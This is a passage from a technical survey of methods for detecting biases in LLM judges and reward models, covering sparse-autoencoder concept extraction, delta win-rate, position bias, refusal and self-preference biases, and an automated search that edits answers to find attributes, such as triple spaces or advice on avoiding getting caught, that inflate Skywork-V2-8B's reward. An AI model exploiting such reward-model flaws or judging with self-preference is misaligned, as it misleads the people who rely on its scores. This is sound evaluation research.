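Wedgwood and colleagues trained one SAE on all three datasets together, arguing that human annotators differ between datasets while a judge is the same everywhere. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset. The argument is a good reason to estimate a judge's preferences on the combined data, but it has little bearing on the SAE, which is trained without the verdicts. The SAE is affected by how varied the answers are, and Movva and colleagues warn that more diverse data may need more than 32 features.

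### Naming a feature and testing the name

At this point, a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, Wedgwood and colleagues took the five pairs with the largest values, positive or negative, and asked gpt-5.1 what difference they shared. The instructions, taken from Movva and colleagues, require a concrete property of answer A, so "is helpful" is too vague. If all the B answers discuss the environment and none of the A answers do, the name should be "does not discuss the environment". This is why so many names have the form "does this instead of that", such as "directly fulfills the user's potentially sensitive request instead of refusing to answer".

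Five examples can suggest a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers tested each name on 100 other pairs on which the feature had a large value. They showed gpt-5-mini the name and the two answers, and asked whether the name better fitted A, B or neither. If the name is right, gpt-5-mini should tend to choose A when the feature is positive and B when it is negative.

A permutation test then checks whether the match could be due to chance. It measures how strongly the 100 choices are associated with the 100 feature values, shuffles the choices at random many times, and counts how often a shuffled set matches at least as well. If 3 shuffles in 1,000 do, the p-value is about 0.003. But with 32 features, a cutoff of 0.05 would accept one or two meaningless names on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, so the name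 in this example would fail. Wedgwood and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its name passes the corrected cutoff.

The threshold for passing is lower than that word suggests. If gpt-5-mini never answered "neither", a name would pass if it led to the right answer on about 67 of the 100 pairs, compared with 50 by guessing.

Movva and colleagues were more thorough, generating five candidate names for each feature from different sets of examples and keeping the best. They tested each candidate on a random sample of 300 pairs from all those that activated the feature, even weakly. They defined fidelity as the correlation between the feature's values and the model's choices, coded as +1, 0 or −1. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Fidelity averaged 0.33 across all their SAE features, which is well above chance, but the names leave most of the variation in feature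 values unexplained.

### Delta win-rate

Only now do the verdicts come in. For each named feature, Wedgwood and colleagues took the pairs on which it was active and fitted a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta D+\gamma x)$$

$D$ is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and $x$ is the difference in word count between the answers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The regression estimates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the verdicts. Delta win-rate is how much the predicted chance of winning changes when the feature's sign flips from negative to positive, averaged over the $n$ pairs:

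$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta+\gamma x_i)-\sigma(\alpha+\gamma x_i)\Big]$$

As an invented example, suppose the regression gives an intercept $\alpha$ of −0.2 and an effect $\beta$ of 0.5 for a feature named "opens with a compliment". If the two answers are the same length, $x=0$. If only B opens with a compliment, A's chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45.0%. If only A does, its chance is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57.4%. The delta for this pair is the difference, 12.4 percentage points.

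Now suppose $\gamma=0.6$, so the judge also tends to choose longer answers, and in another pair A is much longer, with $x=1.5$. The compliment raises A's chance from $\sigma(0.7)$, or 66.8%, to $\sigma(1.2)$, or 76.9%. This rise of 10.0 points is smaller than in the first pair because A was already likely to win. If these were the only two pairs, the delta win-rate would be the average of the two rises, 11.2 points.

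The researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data to get a 90% confidence interval. They also ran it with human choices in place of the judge's verdicts. Because the SAE used neither the choices nor the verdicts, the features are the same in both cases and the deltas are comparable. If people's delta for compliments were 4 points and the judge's were 11, the judge would reward compliments more than people do, which is bias under the human definition.

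In their main text, Wedgwood and colleagues describe delta win-rate as holding the other features constant, but the formula in their appendix adjusts only for length. This matters when features occur together. Suppose a judge dislikes refusals, so that refusing lowers an answer's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and doesn't care whether an answer mentions being an AI. If 80% of the answers that mention it also refuse, and the rest match their rivals on everything the judge cares about, the feature "mentions being an AI" will get a delta of −16 points despite having no effect. Movva and colleagues, whose delta also adjusts only for length, checked for this by putting the ten strongest features from each of five datasets into a joint regression for that dataset. Of the 50 features, 47 still predicted people's choices.

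Another weakness is that $D$ records only the sign of a feature, so a pair where the feature is barely active counts as much as one where it is very strong. But the names in the judge study passed their test on strong cases only.

A delta also doesn't measure how often a feature comes up, so Movva and colleagues report each feature's frequency alongside it. In their Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request had a delta of −31 points and was active in 16% of pairs, while markdown formatting had a delta of +19 points and was active in 45%.

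Even a large, well-estimated delta can be easy to misread, because the concept's name may suggest the wrong reason for a real pattern. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability had a delta of −34 points, probably because people were rejecting irrelevant content. When the researchers read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. For example, a user who wanted ideas for formal outfits got advice on renting clothes to protect the environment. A dislike of environmentalism seemed an unlikely explanation, since most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

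Movva and colleagues found some evidence that their features matter beyond the regression. Annotators gave written explanations for some of their choices in Community Alignment. In a random sample of 5,000 pairs with explanations, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In a more demanding test, they reversed the votes on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature, where people had mostly voted for the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety tests, where guessing would get 25%. A reward model trained on the data with those votes reversed got 46.2%, and its other scores hardly changed. The researchers had therefore used the feature to find examples that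 taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Outside researchers can't run this kind of test on a commercial judge, because they can't retrain it.

### Five ways to extract features

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the SAE with four alternatives, each of which also produces 32 features per pair.

The simplest method is PCA on the same differences, keeping the first 32 components. Another method trains a larger SAE with 128 features and uses Lasso regression to choose 32 of them. Lasso predicts the judge's verdicts with a penalty proportional to the sum of its coefficients' absolute values. This penalty drives many coefficients to exactly zero and leaves the most useful features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the same sequence of encoding, selecting and naming as a general recipe for text analysis,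 and notes that the selection step can control for other variables. Without a control for length, Lasso may well pick features that mostly stand in for length.

The two supervised methods begin by training a small neural network to predict the judge's verdicts. For each answer, the network receives the answer's embedding $r$, the prompt's embedding $p$, their entry-by-entry product and the absolute differences between them, 6,144 numbers in all. It passes these through layers of 512, 128 and 32 units, then computes a single score from the last layer's 32 numbers. The difference between the two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. After training, the researchers apply either PCA or an SAE to the 32-unit layer and try to name the resulting components or features.

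To measure how predictive the features were, they fitted a logistic regression to all 32 on 80% of the pairs and computed its AUC on the remaining 20%. The table gives the AUC for each judge and the number of features whose names passed the test, shown as a range where it varies by judge.

| Method | Named features (of 32) | gpt-5.1 | claude-sonnet-4.5 | gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
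| SAE on differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE with Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE gives more than four times as many named features as PCA, and its AUC is only 0.01 to 0.02 lower. Movva and colleagues found almost the same thing on human feedback, where an average of 19.6 SAE features and 4.9 PCA components passed their test. Their datasets and test were different, so the SAE's advantage over PCA is probably real. Lasso recovers the small loss in AUC, but for at least one judge it loses 11 of the 18 named features.

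### Why sparsity helps naming

Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the SAE's advantage to sparsity, which is plausible given how the naming step works. If a PCA component mixes friendliness with length, the answers in the five pairs at its extreme will differ in both. The naming model may call the component "uses a friendly tone", but that name will fail on pairs where the answers are equally friendly and differ only in length. The SAE represents the difference in each pair with only about four active features, so a high value on one feature is more likely to have a single cause.

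Sparsity can't fully explain PCA's poor result, though. Movva and colleagues also skipped the decomposition and used the 32 of the 1,536 embedding coordinates that varied most between answers. These coordinates aren't sparse either, yet an average of 12.7 of them received passing names, compared with 4.9 for PCA. PCA may do badly partly because each component has to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Real differences between answers overlap, as friendliness and informality do, so after the first few components the remaining directions may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

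### Why supervision helps prediction

An unsupervised method uses its 32 features to represent whatever varies most between answers. If only one answer recommends outdoor activities in half the pairs in a dataset, the SAE will probably have a feature for that, even if it has no effect on verdicts. The supervised network ignores such differences because it is trained only to predict the verdict.

The same training makes its features hard to name. The network's score is a weighted sum of its 32 numbers, so training doesn't push it to separate different grounds for preferring an answer. One number might rise with useful detail, a warm tone and the absence of a disclaimer, because all three make the judge more likely to prefer an answer. Applying an SAE to that layer brings the count of named features to only 4 to 6, which suggests that sparsity helps little once training has mixed the concepts.

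Wedgwood and colleagues report that supervision improves predictiveness by up to 138%. They count from 0.5, the AUC of guessing. For gpt-5.1, the best unsupervised methods reach 0.63, which is 0.13 above guessing, and the supervised methods reach 0.81, which is 0.31 above it:

$$\frac{0.81-0.5}{0.63-0.5}-1=\frac{0.31}{0.13}-1\approx 1.38$$

The 138% increase is 29% when measured from zero. The 138% is also the largest of the three corresponding figures, ahead of about 113% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 100% for gemini-3-flash. Because the AUCs are rounded to two decimal places, the 138% could be anything from about 126% to 152%.

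The researchers take the gap as a sign that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts is strongly nonlinear, but the supervised network has other advantages that could also explain it. Its inputs include the prompt and each answer's embedding, not just the difference, and it can use all 1,536 dimensions to compute its 32 numbers. A plain logistic regression on the full embeddings would help distinguish these explanations. The appendix mentions one that uses the same inputs as the network, but gives no result.

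The supervised AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 may also be too high. The researchers split the data into training and test pairs once for the network and once for the regression that measures AUC, and they don't state whether the two splits are the same. If they aren't, the network was trained on the verdicts for many of the pairs used to test its features.

### How much of a judge's behaviour the axes cover

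If we take the supervised AUC as a rough measure of what is predictable from embeddings, the SAE captures 0.11 of a possible 0.31 for gpt-5.1, or 35%. It captures 44% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 47% for gemini-3-flash. These figures use all 32 features, including the 14 without a passing name, so the 18 named axes alone probably capture less.

Movva and colleagues did better on human choices. On average, their SAE features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on Chatbot Arena. The two sets of percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one is relative to a reward model that reads the text and the other to a network that reads embeddings. Still, these results give no evidence that a judge's choices are easier to summarise in a few axes than people's.

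Wedgwood and colleagues report that the human annotator and a given judge chose the same answer on 68% to 70.5% of these pairs. Used to predict the judge's verdict, the human choice would have an AUC of roughly 0.69 to 0.71, higher than the 0.61 to 0.66 of the SAE features. Another judge's verdict would have an AUC of about 0.82, close to that of the supervised network. Much of what decides a verdict therefore also influences people and other judges, but the 32 features miss it.

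A good part of the judge's behaviour that the axes don't cover presumably reflects quality rather than hidden bias. One answer may address the question while the other misses the point, or may give better advice, and such differences are hard to express as an axis that means the same thing for every prompt. The uncovered part could still include many biases, so a feature's absence from the 18 axes is only weak evidence that the judge is indifferent to it.

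More axes could probably be found in the same data. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each dataset and obtained 76 named features: 22 on Chatbot Arena, 31 on Community Alignment and 23 on PRISM. Wedgwood and colleagues drew on the same three sources but trained a single SAE with 32 features, and obtained 18 named features. Some of the 76 surely overlap, and the naming procedures differed, but 32 features were probably too few for the combined data.

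## Which known biases concept extraction recovers and which it misses

Wedgwood and colleagues present their axes as clearly recovering one known bias, which is that judges favour refusals more than people do. The axes can't represent position bias, and the main analysis adjusts for length. The evidence of self-preference comes mainly from knowing which company's model wrote each answer.

### Position

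Wedgwood and colleagues measured position bias by counting how often each judge picked the second answer. The order was randomised, so an unbiased judge should pick the second answer half the time, and humans did so almost exactly. gpt-5.1 picked it 53.1% of the time, claude-sonnet-4.5 61.2% and gemini-3-flash-preview 52.1%. An unbiased judge would show even Gemini's small excess by chance less than once in a billion tries.

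No feature built from the difference between two texts could have shown position bias. The embedding model reads each answer separately, so an answer gets the same embedding whether the judge sees it first or second. Swapping the answers turns the difference $d$ into $-d$, so a friendliness feature with a value of 2 becomes −2. But B is the second answer in every pair, so the SAE has no variation in position to learn from.

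The bias affects the regressions behind delta win-rate through the intercept $\alpha$. If a feature has no effect and the answers are equally long, the predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(\alpha)$. Claude picks A 38.8% of the time, which gives $\alpha=\ln(0.388/0.612)\approx-0.46$. Delta win-rate is the difference between two predictions with the same $\alpha$, so most of the bias's effect cancels. The bias doesn't affect AUC, because adding a constant to every prediction leaves their order unchanged.

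Randomizing the order of the answers is still the right design for studying the other axes, because if the longer answer had usually come second, Claude's preference for the second position would have looked like a preference for length. To find position bias itself, researchers have to look inside an open-weight judge, where it is represented in certain attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt).

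A simple model gives a sense of how large Claude's bias is. Suppose a share $p$ of its verdicts always goes to the second answer and the rest split evenly. Then

$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=0.612,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=2\times0.612-1=0.224$$

About 22% of Claude's verdicts would then not depend on what the answers say. Like the 61.2%, this is a net figure, so the total would be higher if Claude also sometimes chose the first answer regardless of content.

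The model also predicts how often each judge agrees with people on verdicts that depend on content. Verdicts that ignore content should match the human choice half the time by chance. For Claude, these are 22.4% of verdicts and contribute 11.2 points of its 68.0% agreement. The other 56.8 points come from the 77.6% of verdicts that depend on content, which implies that Claude agrees with people on about 73% of those.

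| Judge | Second answer wins | Implied $p$ | Agreement with people | Implied agreement on the other verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1 | 53.1% | 6.2% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 61.2% | 22.4% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 52.1% | 4.2% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

Under this model, position bias more than explains why Claude agrees with people least often. The model probably overstates how much position bias lowers Claude's agreement, because order tends to matter most when two answers are close in quality, and any judge would struggle to match people on those pairs.

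Position bias also distorts the comparison of deltas. Verdicts that don't depend on content pull every delta towards zero, so if Claude's other verdicts had a delta of 10 points on some axis, its measured delta would be 7.8. Claude can therefore seem to give an axis less weight than people do only because it sometimes picks the second answer regardless of content.

### Refusals

Stefan Pasch had already reported in 2025 that language model judges prefer refusals more than people do. Three of Wedgwood and colleagues' axes relate to this preference. Claude's delta was about four points lower than people's on fulfilling a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing, while the other two judges' deltas were closer to people's. Claude's and gpt-5.1's deltas were both about six points lower than people's on fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests. Claude was the only judge with a negative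 delta on the third axis, which is expressing a personal stance or identity without disclaimers about being an AI.

Some of these results are stronger than others. If people's delta on sensitive requests were 18 points, Claude's position bias alone would reduce its delta by about four points, which is the whole gap between them. Position bias can't explain gpt-5.1's six-point gap, because under the same model of position bias, only about 6% of its verdicts ignore content. It also can't explain Claude's negative delta on disclaimers, because position bias shrinks a delta without changing its sign.

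Sampling error also matters. With four of 32 features active per pair, the average feature is active in about 3,500 pairs, so the gap between a judge's delta and people's would have a standard error of roughly two points. A six-point gap is about three standard errors, and a four-point gap is about two. Wedgwood and colleagues picked out axes with large gaps from 18 axes across three judges, so a few four-point gaps could be due to chance.

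The size of the gap also depends on whose choices represent human preferences. Some of the human choices come from Chatbot Arena, whose users tend to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues also found that answers there lost 21 points for cautious, noncommittal framing and 14 for avoiding sexual content. The effect of avoiding sexual content did not change when they removed the 8.8% of pairs in which an answer explicitly refused. In HH-RLHF, which Wedgwood and colleagues did not use, the preference is reversed, and answers lose 14 points for engaging with violent or illegal requests.

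Preferences like these can change which models look best. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's leaderboard with the votes reversed on 1,000 refusal pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. A judge that favours refusals more than Arena's users do is biased under the human definition, but many developers would prefer its verdicts to the users'.

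### Self-preference

Wedgwood and colleagues found that gpt-5.1 preferred answers by OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The axis about fulfilling harmful requests was active in about 25% of the cases where gpt-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not. The researchers think this likely explains some of the discrepancy.

The idea is presumably that more of the OpenAI answers were refusals, and that gpt-5.1 rates refusals higher than people do. But the paper describes the feature as "active for the OpenAI response", which could also mean that the OpenAI answer was the compliant one. In that case the axis would make the 12-point gap harder to explain.

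The 25% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs, and a refusal feature could easily be active in more. If this feature is active just as often when gpt-5.1 and people agree, it doesn't explain their disagreements.

Even on the favourable reading, the axis seems to explain little of gpt-5.1's 12-point preference for OpenAI answers. Flipping the axis's sign swaps which answer refuses, so a six-point gap in delta means the refusing answer wins about three points more often with gpt-5.1 than with people. If the OpenAI answer were the one refusing in a quarter of its comparisons, this would account for $0.25\times3=0.75$ of the 12 points. The contribution could be larger if gpt-5.1 and people disagree more about refusals in these pairs than in others.

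The other 11 points or so may not all be self-preference. Wedgwood and colleagues compare gpt-5.1 with people but don't use a control like Roytburg and colleagues', so the 12 points include any other difference between the model's judgements and people's that favours OpenAI's style.

### Length and formatting

The main analysis can't detect a length bias, because delta win-rate holds length fixed. When Movva and colleagues removed the control for length, the same method found features resembling length among the preferences in their human data. The regressions for the three judges estimate a length effect ($\gamma$), but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report it.

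Length does surface in a separate analysis of academic advice from the Reddit forum askacademia. Many of the features there are proxies for wordiness and formality, and gpt-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments. If the regression adjusts for word count, as it does in the main analysis, a wordiness feature can only capture what a linear adjustment misses. That could be formality, detail, or length itself, if the first hundred extra words matter more than the next hundred.

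In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions from the same forum with answers that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. Length was the factor that best separated the answers GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote to score high from those they wrote to score low. However, models may not judge answers the same way they write them. On a summarisation task, the factors behind GPT-4o's choices matched people's closely when it judged summaries (a rank correlation of 0.82) but hardly at all when it wrote them (0.16).

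It is therefore hard to say whether concept extraction found or missed length bias in these three judges, especially as Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test for it by padding or shortening answers.

Comparing a judge with people can't reveal a bias they share equally, and a preference for lists could be one. Movva and colleagues easily recovered this preference from human choices. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset, although they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Wedgwood and colleagues concentrate on axes where judges and people differ, and formatting is not among the gaps they discuss. If a judge likes lists exactly as much as people do, the gap is zero, even though the judge would fail an edit test that changed only the formatting.

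### Concreteness and empathy

Wedgwood and colleagues also report two axes that they describe as previously unknown preferences. One contrasts concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes with flexibility and uncertainty. All three judges had a positive delta on this axis, while people had a negative one. The other contrasts personal growth, challenge and resilience with emotions, empathy or spirituality. Both people and judges leaned towards the emotional side, but the judges leaned at least seven points further.

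A seven-point gap is unlikely to be sampling error. All three judges show the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because any two judges agree on about 82% of pairs.

The meaning of the axes is less certain. The first axis's name combines several ideas, and people don't seem to dislike concreteness in general. In Movva and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment, answers gained 17 points for emphasising actionable steps over abstract advice about mindset, and lost 25 for offering cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details. The human and judge deltas on the first axis may have more to do with tradition or rigid procedure than with concreteness.

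Both axes may also come largely from Community Alignment. In that dataset, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt and was asked for "diverse values", so the answers differ in themes like tradition, resilience and well-being. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ more in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. If the axes come mainly from Community Alignment, they describe how judges choose between answers written to express different values, and may have little bearing on ordinary answers.

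Relevance could also explain some of the effect, as it did when annotators rejected unrequested advice about sustainability. An answer about resilience may lose because the user wanted sympathy, or because it didn't address the question. Rewriting answers to be more concrete or more empathetic, then having the judges evaluate them again, would help separate these explanations.

### Reddit votes and legal advice

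The findings about academic and legal advice come from 10,418 pairs of comments on two Reddit forums, askacademia and legaladvice, with gpt-5.1 as the only judge. Users' votes on the comments determine the "human choice". On the legal forum, gpt-5.1's delta was about 16 points higher than Reddit users' on each of two axes. The first measures preference for detailed advice over just telling the user to contact the police, and the second measures preference for clarifying facts or formal processes over suggesting steps such as surveillance technology or lawsuits.

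Wedgwood and colleagues think this suggests that gpt-5.1 is more cautious than Reddit users about people taking matters into their own hands. The surveillance and lawsuits axis fits that reading, although a lawsuit is a formal legal process. The police axis fits it less well, since a judge biased toward detail would prefer specific advice to "call the police" whether or not it was also cautious.

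A more basic problem with these comparisons is that gpt-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes on only about 30% of pairs, compared with 70% agreement with people on the main dataset. Random guessing would give 50%, and with this many pairs, chance would rarely move that by more than a percentage point. Reversing every gpt-5.1 verdict would therefore match the votes about 70% of the time.

A model trained on the votes predicts them with 72% to 73% accuracy overall and 65% to 80% on individual forums, according to the Stanford researchers who built the original version of this dataset. It would be surprising if gpt-5.1, which was not trained on the votes, disagreed with Reddit's users almost as often as that model agrees with them.

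Reddit users and gpt-5.1 may really have opposite tastes. Wedgwood and colleagues found that users favoured concise, informal comments, and Movva and colleagues' analysis of a wider set of Reddit forums partly supports this. Informal language raised a comment's chance of winning by 7 points, and concise, direct advice raised it by 31. But long explanations or personal anecdotes raised it by 29, so users don't consistently reward brevity. Oh and colleagues found that the strongest factors in users' choices on askacademia were whether a comment answered the question (0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1) and how much helpful information it added (0.19). These effects are weak, but a capable judge should have the same preferences, which would push agreement above 50%.

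The way Reddit votes accumulate could also matter. Earlier comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the Stanford researchers inferred a preference only when the later comment had the higher score. Scores are also public, and a high score attracts more votes. These effects weaken the link between votes and quality, but on their own they would move agreement towards 50%. Agreement would fall to 30% only if voters also favoured things that gpt-5.1 rates poorly, such as the flippant jokes that Movva and colleagues found Reddit users reward.

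A mistake in handling the data could be a simpler explanation for the figure. In Stanford's labels, 1 means that users preferred the first comment and 0 that they preferred the second. Code that treated the label as the position of the winner, counting from zero, would reverse every human choice and turn 70% agreement into 30%. Forgetting to update the labels after shuffling the comments would instead give about 50% agreement. There is no direct evidence that the labels were reversed, but this is easy to check because the dataset includes both comments' scores, and the comment marked as preferred should have the higher one.

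If the vote labels were reversed, the legal and academic findings would mean something different. gpt-5.1's preference for long, formal academic comments would stand, because its deltas don't use the votes, but people's deltas would change sign. If gpt-5.1 had a delta of +10 on some axis and people had −6, the 16-point gap would shrink to 4. The study also reports that Reddit users rate automated replies pointing to outside resources highly, while gpt-5.1 strongly disfavours them. That would be a surprising preference for people who came to read advice, and with the labels reversed, both users and gpt-5.1 would dislike such replies. Until someone explains the 30%, these two forums are poor evidence of how gpt-5.1 differs from people.

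### Patterns in a benchmark

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o instead of embeddings to search for patterns in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark for reward models. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether an answer has more than 300 words, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A statistical test then checks whether each pattern is associated with the benchmark's chosen or rejected answers, and a second test repeats the check on held-out data.

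The table gives an example from each part of the benchmark. The odds ratio compares the odds of the stated outcome for answers with the pattern and answers without it, so 1 means no association.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Significant patterns | Example | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
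| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Maths | 4 | "Step by step" | Chosen | 3.8 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | – | – | – |

The strongest pattern, with an odds ratio of 161, was a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information. In the held-out data, every answer with this pattern was chosen.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their method recovers known biases of reward models, but they ran it on the benchmark without any reward model. In Focus, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were rejected, and the odds ratio implies that about 42% of shorter ones were. This is the opposite of the usual length bias, in which evaluators prefer long answers. A reward model that scored long answers higher would do badly on Focus, while one that scored them lower could do well without assessing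 quality. The pattern doesn't show whether any reward model actually gains or loses marks this way.

The same paper has good evidence that a pattern in a dataset need not influence a model trained on it. The researchers took ten patterns from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, edited them out of examples, and checked whether the predictions of two trained classifiers changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The test did not show that either relied on the pattern with the highest odds ratio, though it used only 27 examples for that pattern. In film reviews, words like "excellent" tended to appear with positive labels, but none of the 13 word patterns they tested had a significant effect when removed.

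Apologetic words in the Safety part may be similar. If the benchmark's makers consider refusal correct, a correct answer will normally include an apology, and a reward model could score that answer higher even if the apology itself has no effect on the score.

Movva and colleagues' findings about people have the same limitation. They describe which answers people chose in particular datasets, and the researchers caution that the features may not have caused those choices. A reward model trained on the data could still learn from these features, but studying the data alone can't show that it did. Wedgwood and colleagues' results are at least about judges, because they collected the judges' own verdicts.

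Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns in the precise instruction-following part and found none significant, but this result is also ambiguous. The chosen and rejected answers may have no consistent surface differences, or they may differ in ways that a line of code can't easily express, such as whether an answer obeys the particular instruction in its prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

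## Biases proposed by a language model and tested by editing answers

Concept extraction and searches for patterns in a benchmark find correlations, but another family of methods tests for biases by experiment. A language model, the proposer, reads some answers and describes a possible bias in a sentence. A second model, the rewriter, edits answers to add or remove the attribute described, and the evaluator scores both versions. If the proposer suggested "opens with a compliment", the rewriter could add "Great question!" to the start of the short egg answer, and the change in score would estimate the compliment's effect.

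This method requires only texts and verdicts, but it can test attributes that an embedding may barely capture, such as extra spaces between words. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, had a language model compress a set of choices into written principles, then checked whether a model following those principles made the same choices. It didn't edit the answers, so it couldn't show that a principle had caused any of the choices.

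### Two objectives

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for attributes that raise a reward model's score but that a reference judge dislikes. For an attribute $A$, they measure

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{A=1})-r(x,y_{A=0})\big],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[j(x,y_{A=1},y_{A=0})\big]$$

Here $y_{A=1}$ and $y_{A=0}$ are versions of an answer with and without attribute $A$, and $r$ is the reward. The verdict $j$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. $A$ counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

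Suppose the compliment raises the reward by 0.6 on average. It counts as a bias if the judge prefers the version with the compliment in 30% of comparisons, but not if the judge prefers it in 60%, however much the reward rose. This is the same definition of bias as the human one, except that the judge is a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of people.

### The search

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had language models generate user prompts for each. They searched for biases in each topic separately, because a reward model may show a bias only on some kinds of request. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

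The proposer then compared several answers to the same prompt. The researchers reversed the scores it saw, so that the answer with the highest reward appeared to have the lowest, and asked it which features were more common in low-scoring answers. This made the proposer look for flaws in answers the reward model had rated highly. The instructions didn't mention reward model biases, to make the proposer less likely to recite known ones.

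After merging similar suggestions, the researchers had 64 candidate attributes per topic, and gpt-5-mini edited answers to add each one. The search dropped the candidates with the lowest reward gains, then those the judge favored most, and kept the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate has both a higher reward gain and less favor from the judge. A language model wrote four variations on each of the 16, and the cycle repeated until the search had tested 320 attributes and kept 10.

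The bias "triple spaces between words" had an unexpected origin in a typo in one of the answers to questions about political opinions. The typo led the proposer to suggest spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. Both candidates probably stayed near the frontier because the judge preferred the versions with these faults only 6% and 0% of the time, respectively. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91 and led to the triple-space bias.

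The researchers then tested the remaining candidates on new prompts, with answers edited by three models: gpt-5-mini, claude-haiku-4.5 and grok-4.1-fast. Statistical tests and a manual check for duplicates and harmless attributes left 17 candidates, from seven of the 20 topics. In a final test on another unseen set of prompts, a bias had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters. The researchers checked this by doubling the middle of the three p-values and multiplying it by 17, the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.4 would give $2\times0.002\times17=0.068$, which is above their cutoff of 0.01, so the candidate would fail. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

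Wang and colleagues also checked whether repeated rounds improve on best-of-N search, which generates many candidates at once and keeps the best. They compared a five-round search with four variations per surviving attribute, a three-round search with eight, and a single-round search, each using 320 attributes. The five-round search scored highest and the single-round search lowest on a measure that rewards strong biases and discounts near-duplicates. But they ran each search only once, and only six topics yielded biases that passed validation, so the ranking is tentative.

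### Biases of Skywork-V2-8B

The reward model in these experiments was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. It is also the less biased of the two reward models in the JudgeBiasBench table above.

The researchers first measured formatting biases that Zhang and colleagues had already studied. On 512 varied prompts, bold text raised the reward by 0.39, while emojis lowered it by 2.20 and exclamation marks by 1.02. This roughly matches their results for FsfairX. Lists made almost no difference on these prompts (+0.02) but raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. Because the researchers supplied these attributes themselves, the result supports the editing and scoring steps but not the language model's ability to propose biases.

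The table gives six of the ten biases that the search found and the final test confirmed. The ranges cover the three rewriters.

| Attribute | Topic | Reward gain | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
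| Technical terms explained in brackets | The model's consciousness | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Common mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical behaviour | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

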